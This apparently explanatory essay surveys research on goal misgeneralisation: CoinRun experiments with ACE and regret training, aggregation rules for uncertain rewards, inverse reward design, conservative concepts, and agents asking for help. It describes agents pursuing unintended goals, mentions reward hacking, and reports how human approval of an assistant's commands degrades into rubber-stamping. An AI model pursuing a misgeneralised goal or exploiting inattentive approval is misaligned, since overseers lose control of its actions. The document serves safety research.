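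ACE can also confuse a borderline case with a disputed one. Both heads might assign 0.5 to an eleventh picture, which shows a faint half-smile above a purple bar. The probability of each kind of disagreement is then $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If both heads still rely on colour and assign 0.95 and 0.90 to a frown above a red bar, the larger of its two probabilities of disagreement is only $0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$. ACE would choose the half-smile first and train one head to output a confident "yes" and the other a confident "no", although the picture is a borderline case for both concepts.

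This problem shrinks as the heads separate, because a clearly mixed picture then has a probability of disagreement near 1 and ranks above any borderline one. The problem remains if the lower bound is set too high, because ACE then runs out of clear conflicts and uses doubtful cases to meet the bound.

D-BAT treats the half-smile differently. If the first model gives a picture 0.5, the penalty is

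$$-\ln\big(0.5\,(1-p_2) + 0.5\,p_2\big) = \ln 2$$

whatever the second model answers, so that picture exerts no pressure on it. DivDis doesn't push heads towards confident answers either. Daniels and colleagues count this against DivDis, because it can leave a head with a blend of two concepts, but for a vague concept some answers ought to stay near 0.5. They mention softer versions of ACE as future work. One such version could skip pictures on which both heads are unsure, though it would then need another way to notice conflicts that neither head has yet learned to see.

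Blond hair was the closest the experiments came to a vague concept. The labelled celebrity portraits showed blond women and dark-haired men, and one head had to learn hair colour while the other learned gender. ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat the other methods on worst-group accuracy. But the dataset records every person as either blond or not, so a head that output 0.5 for light brown hair would not score higher for recognising a borderline case.

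## Can an agent avoid misgeneralisation by keeping several possible goals in view?

Rewards are labels too, because they mark some situations as successes. A method that finds two concepts that fit the same labelled pictures might therefore find two goals that fit the same rewards. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with ACE, which trains classifiers to agree on labelled data and disagree on some of the new data.

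### The CoinRun test of ACE

The agent first trained with rewards in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The rest of the experiment had four steps:

1. The agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in a random place. It moved mostly to the right, received no rewards, and saved the images from its first 50 time steps in each level.
2. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate rewards. One turned out to match reaching the right-hand end, and the other getting the coin.
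3. A person looked at two images, each of which scored highly on one of the candidates, and picked the one that showed success. This choice conveyed one bit of information.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version of the agent did not ask the person and instead maximised the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested both versions on 50,000 further levels. They compared them with a standard agent, trained for 200 million steps on levels with the coin at the end, and with a simple program that moved right and jumped at random.

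| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |
| Prudent ACE, without feedback | 65.4% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Moving right | 55.5% |

Moving right does so well because a randomly placed coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues therefore count only the improvement over this program, which was 16.2 percentage points for ACE and 3.6 for the standard agent, and call ACE's result a more than four-fold improvement. The advantage is smaller when measured by failures. ACE missed the coin in 28.3% of levels and the standard agent in 40.9%, a reduction of about 31%. The prudent agent achieved half of that reduction.

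In some levels, the ACE agent was clearly pursuing the coin. It turned back to get the coin, whereas the standard agent got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

The paper is titled as a solution to goal misgeneralisation, but its evidence comes from one game with two candidate goals, which a person could tell apart at a glance. The paper calls ACE a proprietary algorithm and gives too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. Two of its five authors, including Armstrong, worked for Aligned AI. The abstract says the agent uses no new reward information in the new levels, but this is strictly true only of the prudent version, since the person's choice is information about the reward.

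The comparison also lacks two useful controls. The ACE agent practised in the new levels and the standard agent did not. This extra practice was only 0.05% of the standard agent's training, so it probably explains little of the gain, but a first control, a standard agent that had practised there with the wrong goal, would have shown how much. A second control, an agent trained with true rewards in the new levels, would have shown how many of ACE's remaining failures came from a lack of skill. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title and describes success in one test environment as "a good start".

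### Training where the goals conflict

ACE had to manage without rewards in the new levels. Developers who can supply correct rewards there have another option, minimax regret training. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so it may stop while the agent still ignores displaced coins in a few rare levels. The agent's regret in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible result in that level and its own:

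$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns there. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the regret in a level with a displaced coin can be close to 1 however rare such levels are. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a program that looks for levels with high regret and makes the agent practise on them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this prevents misgeneralisation if training brings the agent's highest regret in any level close enough to the lowest possible value. They assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and the lowest possible value is zero. An agent trained to within $\varepsilon$ of that value therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. Its average regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ in any mix of those levels, including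 one where the coin is always displaced.

They tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. Every regret-based method they tried taught it to find the cheese when only 1% did. The best method worked in all three worlds, even when the two goals called for different behaviour in only one training level in 100,000.

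For that method, the researchers calculated the best possible score in each maze exactly. A developer usually has to estimate it, for example from the agent's highest score so far in that level. In a world with keys and chests, this estimate was so unreliable that one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The levels that separated the goals had few chests, so the agent rarely scored well in them by luck, and its estimated regret there was small. The methods also failed when no training level separated the goals, unless the adversary could create such levels by editing others.

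A language model might provide the missing feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise a similar mouse. They paused its training after two thirds of the planned steps, showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the mouse's runs, and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that the cheese and its location always went together. They then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of these runs. They trained a reward model on its preferences and used that reward model to finish training the mouse in the original mazes.

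This improved the results for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the corner, because the reward model penalised the mouse for going there only when the cheese was elsewhere.

GPT-4 Turbo helped even though it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. It correctly judged whether the mouse had reached the cheese in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Nait El Barj and Sautory assume that developers can't simply train the mouse in the varied mazes, but they ran it there themselves to collect feedback, so a developer in their position could often train it there too.

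### Averages and worst cases

If an agent cannot practise on cases where its possible goals conflict, and cannot ask which goal was intended, it has to act while several goals remain possible. Suppose a robot is told to look after a patient's well-being, which could mean either her comfort or her independence. The robot considers keeping her in bed and bringing her everything (plan A), watching her through cameras and stepping in when she struggles (plan B), and leaving her to manage alone (plan C).

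| Plan | Comfort | Independence | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The prudent CoinRun agent chose by the average, which here favours plan B. But suppose the robot measures comfort from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. The averages become 50, 33 and 5, so it now chooses plan A, although nothing about the patient has changed. The choice depends on the scale because comfort and independence have no common unit. This problem is not visible in CoinRun, where both goals can be scored 1 for success and 0 for failure.

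The worst-case rule ranks each plan by its lowest score. It chooses B whichever scale the robot uses for comfort, because A and C each still have a zero. But its choice depends on where each scale starts. If the robot adds 8 to every independence score, the lowest scores become 8 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, and the rule switches to A. The average would still favour B, because every plan's average rises by the same amount.

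Other rules are sensitive to either the scale of the rewards or their zero points. If the robot minimises its largest regret, it chooses B, which falls 4 short of the best plan on either reading, whereas A and C each fall 10 short on one. Moving a zero point doesn't affect regret, but multiplying comfort by ten raises B's largest regret to 40 and leaves A's at 10, so the robot no longer chooses B. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the rewards. Multiplying a reward by ten then adds $\log 10$ to every plan's total, which doesn't affect the choice, but moving the zero point can change it.

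The designer could rescale each reading so that the worst plan gets 0 and the best gets 1. Rescaling removes both problems but treats every reading as equally important, even if one concerns the patient's life and another her favourite television programme. Somebody has to decide how much each reading matters, because the list of readings doesn't contain that information.

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train several reward models and these disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the mean and the worst case as special cases of a single approach. If the possible rewards for an answer follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it recommends the score

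$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. The weaker that penalty, the more the formula subtracts for disagreement. With $\beta = 1$, an answer on which the reward models agree exactly at 6 keeps its score, while one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 drops to 3.5.

None of these rules helps if the intended reading is missing from the list. The patient may care most about her privacy, which the cameras in plan B would destroy. But the robot considers only comfort and independence, so B looks like the safest compromise. If privacy were on the list and B scored −50 for it, both the worst-case rule and an equally weighted average would reject B.

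Designers can guard against a larger family of rewards instead of a short list. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lets an adversary choose the worst reward for the agent, and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods in several environments. But the family still has to contain the intended reward, and as it grows, more plans look dangerous.

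### The written reward as evidence

An agent can also infer the possible goals from the reward its designers wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this reward as evidence of what the designers want rather than as a definition of it. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a map to reach a target. Its designer prefers it to travel on dirt rather than grass, and she has chosen rewards that work well on the maps she had in mind, but she has forgotten that the world also contains lava.

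The robot assumes that she probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour on her own maps. If $\tilde w$ is the reward she wrote, $w^*$ the one she meant and $\tilde M$ the training map, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi \sim \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\xi$ is a route the robot might take if it followed the written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that route, such as how many steps it spends on each terrain. $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ above) measures how good a designer she is. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava entry in $\phi(\xi)$ is always zero and the value that $w^*$ gives to lava has no effect on the formula. Her written reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about how she values lava. By the same reasoning, an agent in CoinRun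 would remain uncertain whether the designers cared about the coin or the end of the level.

Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that lava is worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward always amounts to using the average reward, which discards the uncertainty the robot has just worked out. Their robot instead uses the worst plausible value for each step, so it goes around the lava. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The robot went to the real target, which registered as the target on both.

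They also had to choose a zero point, since the worst-case rule depends on one. They tried three options, and the best was to compare each route with the average features of the training routes. They suspect this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

This caution makes the robot avoid every unfamiliar thing, even when it would be valuable. It would go around a giant pot of gold just as it goes around lava. The robot also can't infer a reward that its set of possible rewards doesn't include. If every reward in that set were a sum of values given to the amounts of red, green and blue in the terrain, probably none would match what the designer wanted.

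### Conservative concepts

Some researchers would build the caution into the concept itself. Taylor (2016), in a research agenda for MIRI, imagines an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and has to make a screwdriver. If it learns the simplest concept that fits, it may produce a tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to make and still counts as one. If it learns the narrowest concept, it will accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen, so it can't make a new one. A conservative concept lies between these two.

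Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits, but it includes infinitely many numbers unlike any of the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes nine numbers, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" includes seven. The narrowest category contains only 3, 5, 13 and 19.

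With a conservative concept of a burrito, an AI would stay close to the good examples it was shown, none of which contained poison. Without one, the developer would have to show it poisoned burritos as counterexamples, and even an example with botulinum toxin might not teach it to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. Arbital also suggests conservative planning, which would lead the AI to buy ingredients and cook them rather than invent a machine that assembles burritos from molecules. If a plan needs an unusual step, the AI could flag it for a person to check.

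Taylor mentions the option of defining a conservative concept to include only what fits every plausible reading. The robot with two sensors did something similar when it chose the target they agreed on. This approach works only if the overlap between the possible goals contains something worth doing. In CoinRun, the definition would include only coins at the right-hand end, so once the coin was somewhere else, nothing in the level would satisfy it and the agent would have no goal to pursue.

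A conservative concept also has to remain safe when an AI optimises within it. The seven prime numbers are all harmless, but a category of burritos has countless possible members, and an AI that searches it for the cheapest one may find a dangerous exception. Arbital therefore presents conservatism as one safeguard among several.

### Asking when the goals disagree

An agent can also ask a person about disputed cases instead of avoiding them. In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Taylor describes, a system keeps every hypothesis that fits its data so far. It answers on its own only if all of them agree, and otherwise asks the person. If it starts with $n$ hypotheses, one of which is right, and the person never makes a mistake, each of the person's answers rules out at least one hypothesis, so the system needs at most $n-1$ questions. For the two CoinRun goals, one question is enough,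 as it was for ACE. But efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee no longer holds if none of the hypotheses is right.

Making an ordinary agent notice when to ask is harder. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right and let it ask for help in levels where the coin had been moved. The mentor, another agent that had trained in such levels, helped by choosing the next action. In five versions of the experiment, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do, for example when even its most likely action had a low probability.

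All five versions got the coin more often than an agent without help. But they mostly asked for help after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when they came across a coin. Asking at random moments worked better than all five, probably because some of the help came early enough. A detector of unusual situations that used the agent's internal state did about as well as random asking, and its requests were also unrelated to the coin.

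To find out what good timing looks like, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask for help, directly in the test levels. Both did much better than the other methods. The program given the screen image asked in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal state asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% of steps without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin hardly affected the agent's estimate of its future reward. ACE avoided this problem because it worked from saved images, which still showed the coin.

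Researchers have struggled to find better methods for deciding when to ask. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

The theory is more encouraging. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can learn to do well even where some mistakes are permanent. Both its total shortfall and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of time steps. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million.

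The agent has to transfer what it learns between similar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that an action the mentor called safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Whether this holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. Two CoinRun screens with the coin in different places differ in only a few pixels, so a measure that compares whole images would treat them as nearly identical.

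### What a question is worth

Questions take up people's time, so an agent should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its decision by enough to justify the interruption. Suppose the robot is equally unsure whether its patient values comfort or independence. Without asking, its best choice is plan B, which averages 6. If it asks, it can choose A or C to suit her and get 10, so the answer is worth 4. If it is already 90% sure that she values comfort, plan A averages 9, and the answer is worth only 1. If she actually wants privacy, asking "comfort or independence?" won't reveal that unless she can reply "neither".

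*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that makes this calculation. It lists several things the user might mean, gives each a weight, and simulates how the user would answer a question and what it would then do. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. In a test on planning household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, it often calculated that asking first was not worth the trouble. However, another language model simulated the users, and real people may give less helpful answers.

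Language models don't strike this balance by themselves. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models given suitable prompts but no further training either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions when asked to check for ambiguity, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

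Too many questions can also make the answers worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when the company's programming assistant asked for permission to run commands, users approved 97% of the requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

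Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with that check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a safeguard that refers every doubtful case to a person will not work if that person has stopped reading the requests. Users were more critical of whole plans, and rejected 39% of those the assistant presented for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but a plan also shows the user how the assistant has interpreted her goal.
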